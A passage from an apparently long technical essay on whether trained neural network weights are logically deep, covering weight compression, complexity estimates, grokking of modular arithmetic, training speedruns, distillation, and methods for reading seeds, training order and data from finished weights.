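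The depth of the weights depends on how much of this randomness survives in their final values. Suppose each weight contains roughly 11 bits of information, 5 of which depend on accidents. The other 6 would still follow from the training text, so a stored copy of the weights would contain about 9 billion redundant bits. The evidence for a long computation would be weaker than in an exactly repeatable run but still overwhelming, if no other fast program existed. If all 11 bits depended on accidents, a stored copy would contain no redundancy, and the weights would be shallow even relative to the text. Comparing the final weights of two runs that differ only in their rounding would give a first indication of how many bits depend on accidents in a real network, though some bits that differ may still be predictable.

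Developers can remove this randomness. For OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum and how each multiplication and addition is rounded. They also set extremely small numbers to zero on all hardware, and calculated each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. Anyone can repeat a single training step on an ordinary computer and check that every bit matches. The method made training about five times slower than a standard implementation on the same 48 processors.

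That is more than depth requires. A training program only needs to give the same result on one kind of machine, as long as that machine's arithmetic has a short description. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* lists DeepSeek-V4, a much larger model, as having an end-to-end deterministic training system, so exact repeatability is possible at large scale. Whether a network is a candidate for depth therefore depends partly on engineering choices that have little to do with what it learned.

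### What lossless compression finds

A compressor would find any obvious redundancy in trained weights. Most recent measurements are of weights stored in BF16, a 16-bit format with 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent (the power of two that sets the number's size) and 7 for the remaining digits. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, compressed 15 language models to between 10.9 and 11.5 bits per weight with no change to the decoded weights. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, found 11 to 12 bits of information per weight in models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights.

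Nearly all of the savings come from the exponent. Most weights in a network are similar in size, so they share a few exponents. *ZipServ* (2026) reports that the seven most common exponents cover more than 95% of the weights, and that the exponent carries only 2.57 to 2.74 bits of information. The sign and the remaining digits are almost incompressible.

This redundancy is not evidence of training, because it comes from the number format. BF16 can represent a far wider range of sizes than networks use. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculate in *LCT* that random numbers from a bell curve, rounded to BF16, contain 10.46 bits of information each, including 2.55 bits for the exponent, so pure noise compresses slightly better than trained weights.

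What Tan and colleagues describe as a theoretical limit applies only to methods that treat the weights in each matrix as independent draws from a distribution. Their compressor comes within 0.1 bits of that limit, but the weights' Kolmogorov complexity can be far lower. Before training, OPEN-1B's weights were random numbers from a bell curve with its tails cut off. Such a compressor would store them in roughly 10 bits each, or about 16 billion bits in total, yet a short program given the number 42 can generate all of them. The trained weights can also be described in less than a billion bits given the training text, and no standard compressor comes close to that size.

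The redundancy that compressors find cannot make the weights deep, because removing it doesn't take a long computation. Zhang and colleagues decode exponents with lookup tables of about 1,300 bytes, fast enough to decompress each part of a network just before using it. A copy stored in this format is a fast program without the obvious redundancy, so the weights are shallow unless they have a much shorter description.

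### Estimates of complexity during training

In *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (2025), Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues looked for subtler patterns. They trained small networks whose weights can take only two values, so each layer is a grid of zeros and ones. The networks learned to recognize handwritten digits in images of 10 by 10 pixels. The researchers trained 200 networks at each of five sizes, from 8 and 4 units in the two hidden layers up to 128 and 64, on different samples of the data.

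They estimated Kolmogorov complexity with the block decomposition method, which cuts each grid into squares of 4 by 4 bits. A table gives an estimated complexity for every possible square, based on how often small simulated Turing machines produce it. For each distinct square in the grid, the method adds to the total the square's table value and the logarithm of the number of times it occurs. The researchers compared the result with the entropy of the squares, which depends only on how often each square appears.

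Estimated complexity fell as training reduced the loss. In the smallest networks, its correlation with the loss was between 0.72 and 0.81, compared with 0.45 to 0.53 for entropy. In the largest, it was 0.91, compared with 0.85 to 0.87 for entropy. Sakabe and colleagues conclude that training is a form of algorithmic compression.

In a control experiment, they trained a medium-sized network on random inputs with random labels, where it could only memorize. Estimated complexity still correlated with the loss at 0.72 to 0.77, and entropy correlated slightly more strongly. Complexity can therefore fall even when a network finds no pattern in its data. High correlations are also easy to get here, because any two smoothed quantities that decline during training will correlate.

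Bakhtiarifard and colleagues object that reducing ordinary weights to their signs creates a different object, whose complexity may have little relation to the original's. Their method rounds each weight to a fixed number of bits, then applies block decomposition separately to the first bits of all the weights, to the second bits, and so on. In 100 trained image models with up to 100 million weights, the leading bits had lower estimated complexity than random ones, while the low-order bits looked random. In the modulo-97 experiment, the estimate stayed high while the network had only memorized its examples and fell once it could solve new ones.

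For large networks, none of these numbers can be taken as Kolmogorov complexity. A 4-by-4 square of bits has only 65,536 possible patterns. A billion coin tosses fill 62.5 million squares, so practically every pattern occurs, about 950 times on average. Even if the table assigned 100 bits to each pattern, the method would give about 7 million bits, while the true complexity of a billion coin tosses is almost always about a billion bits. The estimate is so low because it doesn't include the positions of the squares. Both groups acknowledge that the method loses sensitivity for large objects. The estimates can still show that two networks differ in their local patterns.

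The two methods also don't measure depth, which is how long a short description of the weights takes to run. A drop in complexity would mean that a stored copy of the weights had become more redundant. This leaves more room for depth, but a string of zeros is also highly redundant, and it is shallow.

### Can decompression time stand in for depth?

In *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity* (2010), Zenil, Delahaye and Gaucherel proposed a practical way to account for computation time. They compressed an image as far as they could, then timed its decompression. The compressed file stands in for the shortest program, and the decompression time stands in for logical depth.

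They tested this on 56 black-and-white PNG pictures of 600 by 600 pixels, averaging at least 30 timings for each. Pictures of microprocessors, faces and cities took the longest. Random dots and plain surfaces were among the fastest, as one would expect from the theory of depth. The slowest picture took 2.46 times as long as the fastest, although the largest compressed file was about 160 times the size of the smallest.

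Decompression time is not in general a lower bound on logical depth, although Zenil and colleagues state that it is. A compressed file and its decoder form one program for the image, so their running time is an upper bound on depth at any significance level above the program's redundancy. For example, a PNG decoder has to work through the whole file format even for a plain white image, which a simple loop could print sooner. Decompression time can also be far less than the depth. If the pixels were digits of pi, the compressor would find no pattern and the decoder would just copy them, even if every short program for those digits were slow.

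A standard decoder does roughly the same small amount of work for each bit of output. In the researchers' tests, decompression time grew in proportion to image size. Decompression times that vary by a factor of 2.46 may help sort pictures, but they can't distinguish an object that took a second to compute from one that took a month.

The method works no better for neural networks. Random numbers drawn from a bell curve compress to almost the same size as trained weights, and Zhang and colleagues' decoder would perform almost the same table lookups for both. It would therefore take nearly the same time to decode OPEN-1B before and after training.

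Given the training text, the training program is a decompressor that turns less than a billion bits into the finished weights in 28 days. The table-based decoder produces the same weights almost at once, but it needs about 18 billion bits. The depth of the weights depends on how much redundancy we allow and on every other program that might produce them, so neither time is the depth.

### Do networks inherit depth from their data?

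A language model might inherit depth from its training text, apart from any depth its training run adds. The text may be deep because it comes from people, who are the product of a long evolution and cultural history.

Hoang and Guerraoui (2018), in *Deep Learning Works in Practice. But Does it Work in Theory?*, conjecture that most real-world data are logically deep, and that even many computers working in parallel could not quickly produce them from their shortest descriptions. They use this to explain why networks with many layers work so well, because each layer adds a step that cannot start until the previous one finishes. Their examples include fractals and living organisms, which develop over months from the information in a single cell.

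The conjecture is plausible, but these examples support it only weakly. A slow process doesn't always involve a long computation, as Bennett's example of old rocks shows. Some fractals are also quick to compute.

Deep training data don't guarantee deep weights. The slow growth law implies that the depth of the weights is unlikely to be much greater than the depth of the data plus the training time, but it sets no lower limit. For example, a training program with a learning rate of zero could read deep text and still return its initial random weights, which are shallow.

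The law does guarantee inheritance in one case. Suppose a network can recite a long, deep text, and the software and prompt that make it do so form a fast program of a million bits. A program that short cannot quickly produce a text that is deep at a significance level much higher than a million bits unless its input is already about as deep. The input here is the weights, so if the text is deep at that level, the weights must be deep too. This requires a long text, because a memorized poem of a few thousand bits cannot be deep at that level, while a text of a hundred million bits could be.

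Depth inherited in this way would be evidence of the history behind the text, not of how much computation the developer spent on training.

### Must interpretation cost as much as training?

The slow growth law does not support the bolder argument that fully interpreting a network must take at least as much computation as the enormous amount it took to produce. The law limits how quickly a process can turn a shallow object into a deep one, but someone who interprets a network already has the weights. If the weights are deep, the long computation is already done, and the law sets no minimum time for extracting an explanation from them.

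The network that learned arithmetic modulo 97 began to solve new problems only after about 1,000 passes through its training examples. But checking its answers for all 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs of numbers takes only about as much work as a few of those passes. If it answers every pair correctly, a single sentence can describe its behavior exactly.

This check does not explain how the weights produce the answers. Explaining that may be much harder than the check, but the difficulty depends on how long it takes to derive the explanation from the weights. In Bennett's terms, this is the depth of the explanation relative to the weights, which can be small even when the weights are very deep.

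Some questions about a network may instead take far more computation to answer than training did. Training OPEN-1B took about 2^72 operations. If a developer used a cryptographically secure generator to produce the initial weights from a random 256-bit seed, recovering the seed from those weights could take up to 2^256 attempts with the best known methods.

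## Could the same network have been made with less computation?

A program lowers the upper bound on the depth of a network's weights if it produces exactly those weights in less time than the training run, without much more redundancy. Producing a different network with the same abilities does not lower the bound, because depth is a property of a particular string of bits and the other network's weights are a different string.

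Almost all research on training with less computation aims to produce networks that perform equally well, whether or not the weights match. Equal performance is a looser standard than computing the same function, which means giving the same output for every input. Two language models can have the same average score and still make different predictions for most sentences. For a network that only adds two numbers, we can check the function completely and compare it with the weights.

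### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113, where 100 + 20 wraps around to 7. Its matrices contain about 227,000 weights in total. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and updated the weights 40,000 times, using all the training pairs each time. The network soon memorized these pairs, but it needed about 10,000 updates to answer nearly all the others correctly. The whole run took about 6 × 10^14 operations, at the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token.

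Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds. For each of five frequencies k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), it places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and sums wrap around at 113 because a full turn leads back to the start. For each possible answer c, the network combines terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which all reach their maximum only when c is correct. When they replaced the network's outputs with a sum of these terms, using five fitted coefficients, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10^-7 to 4.7 × 10^-8.

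Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gives a formula for the weights themselves. His network adds two numbers n and m modulo p. It has N hidden units, each with one weight for every possible value of n, one for every possible value of m and one for every possible answer q. That makes 3Np weights, or 145,500 for p = 97 and N = 500. The weights of hidden unit k are:

- cos(2πkn/p + φ₁) for the first number,
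- cos(2πkm/p + φ₂) for the second number,
- cos(2πkq/p + φ₁ + φ₂) for the answer.

The angles φ₁ and φ₂ are random and differ from unit to unit. Each unit adds its weights for n and m, squares the sum and multiplies the result by its weight for each answer q. The network then adds up these products over all units and chooses the answer with the highest total.

Squaring the sum of two cosines produces their product, which contains the cosine of the two angles added together. After multiplication by the third weight, the total for answer q is

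½ × the sum over k of cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p),

plus other terms whose angles are still random, so that they nearly cancel when N is large. For example, 60 + 50 is 110, which is 13 modulo 97. For q = 13, n + m − q is 97, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. The 500 units then contribute 250. For any other q, the angles spread around the circle and the cosines nearly cancel.

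Writing down these weights means computing 145,500 cosines, or roughly 10 million operations. The formula is approximate and becomes more accurate as N grows. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) constructs weights that have exactly zero loss on every pair, with at most 4p hidden units if p is odd. For p = 97, that is 388 units and 112,908 weights.

A program of a few hundred bits can print all 9,409 sums modulo 97 almost at once, so the function, written out as a list, is shallow at any significance level above the program's length. The weights from Gromov's formula are also shallow at significance levels above perhaps 10,000 bits, which should be enough for the formula, a cosine routine and a generator for the random angles.

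### The weights that training actually produced

Gromov also trained this two-layer network by gradient descent. The trained weights were periodic, and their angles nearly satisfied the formula's condition, but some noise remained at the end of training. Trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer hidden units than the formula needs, because training can find angles that cancel better than random ones. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports a similar resemblance for sums of four numbers modulo 11, in a network with 5,000 hidden units.

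The function alone does not determine the weights. Reordering the hidden units along with their weights does not change the function, apart from rounding. A network with 512 hidden units has about 2^3875 such orders, so the function leaves thousands of bits of the file undetermined.

Much of what remains open depends on the random initial weights. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 hidden units and 23,552 weights to add modulo 23. Each hidden unit ended up with just one of the 11 possible frequencies. For a simplified model of training, they prove that the frequency with the greatest initial strength and the best-aligned angles in a unit grows exponentially faster than the rest. Someone with the seed could therefore predict much of the final structure without running the training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics*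 (2026) tries to predict such structure from the statistics of the training data. It notes that training won't necessarily find waves just because the network can use them to represent addition.

The exact weights could still be deep even if their structure is predictable. Suppose each of the 227,000 weights in Nanda and colleagues' network contains 26 bits of information, and fitted waves predict the first 6. A fast program would have to store the other 20 bits per weight, or about 4.5 million bits in total. A training program could compute them instead, and it would probably fit into a million bits because it can generate all its data from the rule for addition. The fast program would then contain at least 3.5 million redundant bits. If the training run is exactly repeatable, the weights are therefore still a candidate for depth at significance levels up to about 3.5 million bits, with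 the run's 6 × 10^14 operations as the upper bound on that depth.

This bound might be much too high. The run applies the same rule to the same training pairs at every step. If the weights had stopped changing by the end of the 40,000 updates, a faster numerical method might find their final values to the last digit. This method would not work if the weights were still changing.

### The falling cost of GPT-2

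OpenAI's language model GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion weights, took 168 hours and roughly $43,000 to train in 2019. Andrej Karpathy's *nanochat*, a project for training small language models, tracks the shortest time in which eight H100 graphics processors have trained a model that beats GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests. The record was 3.04 hours on January 29, 2026, and had fallen to 2.02 hours, at a cost of about $48, by March 4. The last improvement, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, came from a different training dataset.

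In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy attributes the savings to better hardware, software, algorithms and data. Only some of these improvements are relevant to depth, since a chip that does the same arithmetic for less money doesn't change the number of computing steps. The 2026 runs could also use seven years of published methods and better-selected text for free. Their models match GPT-2 only in test score.

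In the NanoGPT Speedrun, participants use the same hardware, eight H100 processors, and compete to be the fastest to train a language model that matches the loss of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) on unseen text. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives the earlier times in this table, and *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) gives the last two.

| Date | Training time |
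|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| Before October 28, 2026 | 39.9 seconds |
| October 28, 2026 | 6.7 seconds |

Some of these gains came from doing the same arithmetic faster. For example, an upgrade to the PyTorch software cut the time by 2.4%. The final step changed what the network has to learn. Brunborg used 37 billion tokens of text to build a table of which tokens most often follow a given sequence, and supplied the network with the likeliest ones as hints. Some test passages, including lines from *Moby-Dick*, occur only one to five times in that text. On these, the loss was between 0.03 and 0.19 with hints, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model trained without them. The network therefore relies on the table for some of what its weights did before, so its training time does not show how long it would take to train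 weights that perform as well without the table.

Another track of the competition counts training steps, which are closer to what depth measures. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that tried to lower the number of steps by changing the optimizer and its settings. In two weeks they reduced it from 2,990 to 2,930, using about 10,000 runs and about 14,000 processor-hours.

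The computation used in this search does not count toward depth, because the program that trains the final network needs only the settings the search found. If those settings take up 1,000 bits, they can add at most about 1,000 bits of redundancy, which hardly matters for a network whose stored weights contain many millions of redundant bits.

### Distillation from an existing network

In distillation, a new network, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. At each position in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities give the student more information than the single token that actually comes next, so the student can often learn with less computation.

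Suppose training the teacher takes 1,000 hours and distillation takes another 50 on the same processors. The student's depth relative to the teacher is at most 50 hours, because the teacher is given, along with the results of its training. A program that starts without the teacher has to train it first, so this route gives an upper bound of 1,050 hours on the student's depth. The slow growth law allows a deep student to appear after only 50 hours of distillation because most of its depth can come from the teacher, and copying the teacher's weights would take even less time.

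A successful distillation does not show that the teacher was deep. For example, the network from Gromov's formula could serve as a teacher for addition, even though writing down its weights took only about 10 million operations.

The second method that Finzi and colleagues use to estimate epiplexity also yields a program that produces the student without running the teacher. The program stores a code for the artificial tokens that the teacher generated, then repeats the student's training on them. But the teacher and a random seed determine those tokens. If the code is 5 billion bits long and a 1-billion-bit program can train the teacher from the available text, then about 4 billion of the stored bits are redundant. Storing the tokens therefore makes the program faster, but the redundancy makes it much easier to reject as an explanation of the student.

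### Forecasting the weights

Some methods skip training steps by predicting future weights. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes the Weight Nowcaster Network of 2023, a small network that learns from past sequences of weights and periodically replaces several ordinary updates with a forecast. NiNo, a 2025 successor, also uses information about how the neurons are connected.

According to *Gradient Flow Matching for Learning Update Dynamics in Neural Network Training* (2025), the Weight Nowcaster Network and its variants typically forecast only a few training steps ahead. *Less is More* (2025) uses a one-layer network to forecast many steps at once, to try to avoid most of the remaining training.

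All of these methods start with weights from the run they are trying to shorten. They also need a trained predictor, sometimes one trained on the histories of other networks. A predictor that jumps from step 900 to step 950 saves 50 steps, but the first 900 still have to be run. The predicted weights also differ at least slightly from those that ordinary training would have reached, so training usually leads to a different network. A correction could restore the exact weights, but its bits would be redundant, like the stored digits in the addition example.

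Other methods learn from a large collection of trained networks, then generate weights for new ones. They take the collection as an input, so the computation that went into training it isn't counted.

*Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) predicts performance instead of weights. It trains many networks side by side and uses the forecasts to select among them. This can reduce the computation needed to find a good network, but it does not lower the bound on that network's depth, because a program could already start with the successful seed and leave out the other runs.

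### Why a failed search does not prove depth

A proof of depth has to cover every fast program, including those nobody has thought of, whereas experiments can test only a few. Karpathy warns that ruling out an idea for faster training is very difficult, and perhaps impossible, because some ideas work only after several attempts.

The training records support that warning. Participants in the NanoGPT Speedrun had set nearly 100 records before Brunborg's hints cut the time by 83%, more than all the other improvements since January 2025 combined. The agents' 10,000 runs lowered the number of steps by only 2%, but further reductions were possible. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a later comparison of 18 AI models, the best model reached 2,726 steps, and the published percentages imply that the human record had fallen to about 2,600.

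In all these searches, the participants were looking for a low loss and could end up with any weights. People have little practical reason to look for a faster way to produce exactly the same weights, so the lack of known shortcuts to them is even weaker evidence of depth.

A failure of training also doesn't show that a function is hard to produce. Gromov's networks could not learn the function n³ + nm² + m. Even after training on 90% of all pairs, they answered at most 1% of the rest correctly, which is about as good as guessing for p = 97. But a program can quickly write down weights for this function by using one hidden unit for each of the 9,409 pairs. Each unit responds only to its own pair and selects the answer for it. Such a network has about 2.7 million weights.

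Gromov's networks learned multiplication modulo p, but he had no formula for the weights. When p is prime, a standard fact of number theory provides one. Modulo 97, for example, every number from 1 to 96 is a power of 5, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents modulo 96. If we label the inputs and outputs by their exponents, the formula for addition modulo 96 also gives weights for multiplication modulo 97, and one more hidden unit can handle products with 0.

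## What can be read about training from the finished network alone?

A network's weights may reveal particular facts about the training run even if nobody can tell whether the weights are deep. By the earlier definitions, each fact is readable, present but hidden, or erased. A fact is readable if a method extracts it quickly, at least with the help that method had. If a method fails, the fact may be hidden, erased, or readable by a different method.

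Few methods use only the weights, so it matters what other information each one needs. Some are trained on other networks whose training history is known, or need labels for part of the answer. Others need the weights from before fine-tuning (further training of an existing network on a smaller dataset). A few need a record of the very fact they test.

### Settings, starting weights and data sources

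The earliest work on this question predicted training settings. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017) predicted a network's optimizer and dataset from its answers to queries. *Classifying the classifier* (2020) used the weights instead, training classifiers on 320,000 snapshots from 16,000 separately trained networks. The classifiers could predict the settings of a training run, and most of the differences between optimizers were in the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums. *Hyper-Representations* (2021) compressed weights into short summaries that predicted settings and test accuracy and contained traces of the training data.

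These methods need many networks with known histories to learn from, but a general-purpose language model can sometimes work without such examples. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks and asked what they had learned to do. Claude recognized all 10 untrained networks as untrained. For four networks that play Atari games, it named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It found which bytes of the console's memory had the largest weights, and for some games it recalled what those bytes represent.

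In one attempt on another task, Claude used a trace of the initialization. Some of the network's inputs were always zero, so training had never changed their weights. Claude reasoned that these weights should still have the exact geometric pattern set at initialization, counted the remaining inputs, and identified the task.

Kundu removed the outer layers of three networks that had learned Python code, romanized Japanese and English, then asked Claude to name the language of each network's training text. Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts. In the study that Kundu replicated, GPT-6 Astra named the language correctly in all six attempts on similar networks, so Claude's failure is only weak evidence that the language is hidden or erased.

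The random starting weights also leave a lasting trace. An untrained language model is already biased toward some tokens, and these biases depend on the seed. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to identify models. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports tests on models with the seeds 42, 123, 1000 and 2000. Every trained model matched its own starting weights with a p-value below 0.01, meaning that an unrelated pair would match this well less than 1% of the time. Models trained on the same data in the same order but from different seeds did not share the trace.

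This test needs candidate starting weights for comparison, so it can check a seed that someone already suspects. Someone could try many seeds, but at a p-value threshold of 0.01, about one wrong seed in a hundred would pass by chance. A search through thousands would need much smaller p-values.

Two training runs can leave different traces even if nobody can interpret them. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that were trained on identical data and differed only in their starting weights or only in the order of the data. A classifier trained on samples of each model's text could tell the models apart by the text they generated, but this did not reveal the order of either model's training data.

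Broad facts about the training data are easier to read. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes a classifier trained to tell collections of web text apart. Given text produced by a language model, the classifier identified surprisingly well which collection the model had trained on. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compared the tokens that models' late layers favor on 250 fixed questions. For each of five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the documented base model ranked among the two most similar candidates. Both methods need a list of candidates to choose from.

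### The order of training stages

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, tested whether a language model keeps a trace of when it learned something. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights, on six datasets one after another. The datasets contained questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, with each person appearing in only one dataset. They replaced the names with random aliases so the model could not use what it already knew about these people.

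The researchers then asked the model about each alias, using a question that had not appeared in the fine-tuning, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. They averaged the activations over the aliases from each stage. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay nearly on a straight line, in the order of training. Four independent runs gave roughly parallel lines.

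Averages over thousands of aliases can show an order even if single aliases are hard to place. The researchers therefore used linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the activations, to classify single aliases by stage. They trained each probe on 80% of the aliases from two stages, labeled by stage, and tested it on the other 20%. Accuracy was above 90% for the first stage versus the last, compared with 50% for guessing. Neighboring stages were harder to distinguish, especially early ones.

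The trace was still detectable after much more training. After the six stages, the researchers trained the model for 30 more passes through all the data in mixed order, which did not reward keeping the stages distinct. The accuracy of newly trained probes fell to about 63%, mostly in the first few passes. With more natural aliases and more varied sentences, accuracy fell from about 80% to 60%.

Recording the stage of each alias in a list of a million, half from the first stage and half from the last, takes a million bits. If a probe is right 90% of the time, correcting its errors takes about 469,000 bits, so roughly half of the stage information is readable. At 63% accuracy, the corrections take about 951,000 bits. The experiment doesn't show whether the unreadable bits are hidden or erased.

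A stage's position on the line reflects both how recently and how much the model trained on it. When the researchers repeated an earlier stage at the end, its average moved to the "most recent" end of the line, and the stages in between sometimes changed order. Training on one stage for 15 passes instead of 5 also moved its average in that direction. Differences in the size of the activations or in the model's confidence did not fully explain the effect.

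Individual training examples left a much weaker trace. In another experiment, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. Probes identified which stage a question came from only about 60% of the time, and could not do so at all after mixed training.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also took a model trained in two stages and fine-tuned it to answer which stage an alias came from. It was right for 79.8% of the aliases left out of the fine-tuning.

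Both the probes and the self-reports needed labels for most of the aliases. The probes also needed the activations, which anyone with the weights can compute. Both methods extend a partly known history to the remaining aliases.

Fewer labels might be enough. Krasheninnikov and colleagues calculated the direction of the line from two of the runs, and that direction also put the stages of the other two in order. A direction calculated from only the last two stages ordered the earlier ones correctly. They suggest that someone could therefore fine-tune a model on new data in a known order and use the resulting direction to study its earlier training, but they did not try this. They also already knew which aliases belonged together when they calculated the averages.

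### Checking a recorded order

A palimpsest is a parchment on which someone has written over an older, erased text that is still faintly visible. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the word for a property of language models, which remember recent training text slightly better than older text. Their test is for a developer, Alice, who has recorded the order of her training data and suspects that Bob's model descends from hers. It has three steps:

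1. Alice calculates how likely Bob's model considers each passage from her training data.
2. She compares this with the likelihood under an unrelated model, because some passages are easier to predict than others.
3. She calculates the rank correlation between the adjusted likelihoods and the passages' positions in her recorded order.

If Alice shuffled her data at random and Bob's model is unrelated to her run, every order is equally likely given his model. The correlation is then close to zero and follows a known distribution, whatever the passages contain, so the chance of a false alarm can be calculated exactly.

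The correlations in the experiments were typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but even a small correlation is strong evidence if there are enough passages. The standard error is about 1/√n for n passages. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 passages is one standard error, which often happens by chance. Over a million passages it is ten standard errors, which has a probability of about 10^-23 by chance.

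Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, which have 1 billion to 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most about 10^-8 in all but six cases. The trace also survived further pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. After its first pass through the data, one OLMo model trained on another 544 billion tokens, and the order of that first pass still gave a p-value below 10^-10.

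Like the recognizers in distinguishing depth, the test can confirm a recorded order but cannot produce an unknown one. Specifying the order of a million passages takes about 18.5 million bits. By a rough calculation, likelihoods that correlate with the order at 0.1 would reduce this by only about 7,000 bits, so sorting the passages by likelihood would give an almost random order. The test also confirms a recorded order only approximately, because swapping a few passages in Alice's record would hardly change the correlation.

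The test can still correct a mistaken record by comparing two candidate histories. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that its likelihoods instead matched the recorded order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10^-60.

The exact order of the passages may be recoverable from the weights, even though the likelihoods reveal so little of it. If training is exactly repeatable, someone with the passages, the code, the settings and unlimited time could try every order and keep those that produce the same weights. If more than one order remains, training has erased the information that would distinguish them.

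### Finding data with the same effect

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes SELECT, a method that searches for data that could replace an unknown fine-tuning dataset. It needs the weights before and after fine-tuning, some details of the training procedure and a large collection of other texts. The difference between the weights before and after is the overall direction in which fine-tuning moved them. For each candidate text, SELECT calculates the direction in which training on it would move the weights. It then adds texts one at a time so that their combined direction matches the observed one as closely as possible.

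For classification tasks, the finished model supplies the label for each text. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 examples of a task, then selected 1,000 passages from Wikipedia to replace them. They used these passages to train a new model and measured its accuracy:

| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, four topics | 66% | 80% | 88% |
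| Factual articles, 14 categories | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 55% | 64% | 81% |

They also tested a Llama model with 3 billion weights that had been fine-tuned on ordinary text. Here they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 3.3 with random texts, 2.3 with selected ones, and 2.0 with the original data.

The weights therefore contain readable information about which data would have a similar effect, which is different from recovering the original data. For the news task, a measure of the distance in meaning between the selected and original texts was 1.07, hardly better than the 1.11 for random passages. Replacing every selected passage with an original one would have lowered it to about 0.69. For the Llama model, the distance was nearly the same for selected and random texts.

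The method came closer to the original data when the collection already contained some of it. Morris and colleagues conclude that someone might be able to locate the actual training examples if they are publicly available. This would again involve recognizing candidates, because the method cannot generate a text that is missing from the collection.

### Reconstructing examples from equations

For some small networks, researchers have reconstructed training images without a list of candidates. The method comes from *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022). It relies on a theorem about certain networks that sort inputs into two classes. If training continues long enough, the weights θ approach, up to their overall scale, a solution of

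θ = sum over i of λ_i y_i ∇Φ(θ; x_i).

Here x_i is a training input, y_i is its class (1 or −1), Φ is the network's output and ∇Φ is its gradient with respect to the weights. The coefficients λ_i are never negative, and are zero except for the inputs closest to the boundary between the classes. Someone who has the weights can search for inputs and coefficients that satisfy the equation. Inputs farther from the boundary do not appear in the equation, so this method cannot recover them.

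Every weight supplies one equation, and the numbers in the training set are the unknowns. *Training Data Reconstruction* (2024) notes that having more equations than unknowns improves the chances of finding the data but doesn't guarantee success. The search often produces many copies of a few images, and a realistic-looking image may never have been in the training set.

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, prove that the equation can have infinitely many solutions. They consider networks with one hidden layer of units that output a weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay active, the gradient changes linearly with the input. For a small enough change v, therefore,

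∇Φ(x) = ½ ∇Φ(x + v) + ½ ∇Φ(x − v).

We can replace the example x with two examples, x + v and x − v, each with half the original coefficient. The sum stays the same, so the new dataset satisfies the equation just as the true one does.

The change can even be arbitrarily large if the training inputs leave some direction unused. Suppose one corner pixel is black (0) in every training image. In the equation, each hidden unit's weights are a combination of training inputs, so the weight on that pixel is zero. The equation would also hold if the pixel had been 1,000 in one image and −1,000 in another. Someone who knows that pixel values lie between 0 and 1 can reject that solution, but the equation doesn't include that range.

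The experiments show the same dependence on prior knowledge. Refael and colleagues trained a network on 500 random points at a distance of 1 from the origin, then started the search at different distances. All the searches satisfied the equation about equally well, but those that started farther away ended farther from the true data. In another test, they added a constant to every pixel of the training images. With a shift of 0.5, the search recovered vague features of a few images, and with a shift of 5 it failed entirely.

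The proof concerns what can be inferred from this equation. It doesn't show that training on the alternative datasets from the same starting weights would produce the same final weights, so someone who knew the starting weights and could repeat the training might be able to rule out many of the alternatives. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) uses the change from the starting weights to the final ones and assumes that all training inputs lie on a sphere of known radius.

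### Different data, same weights

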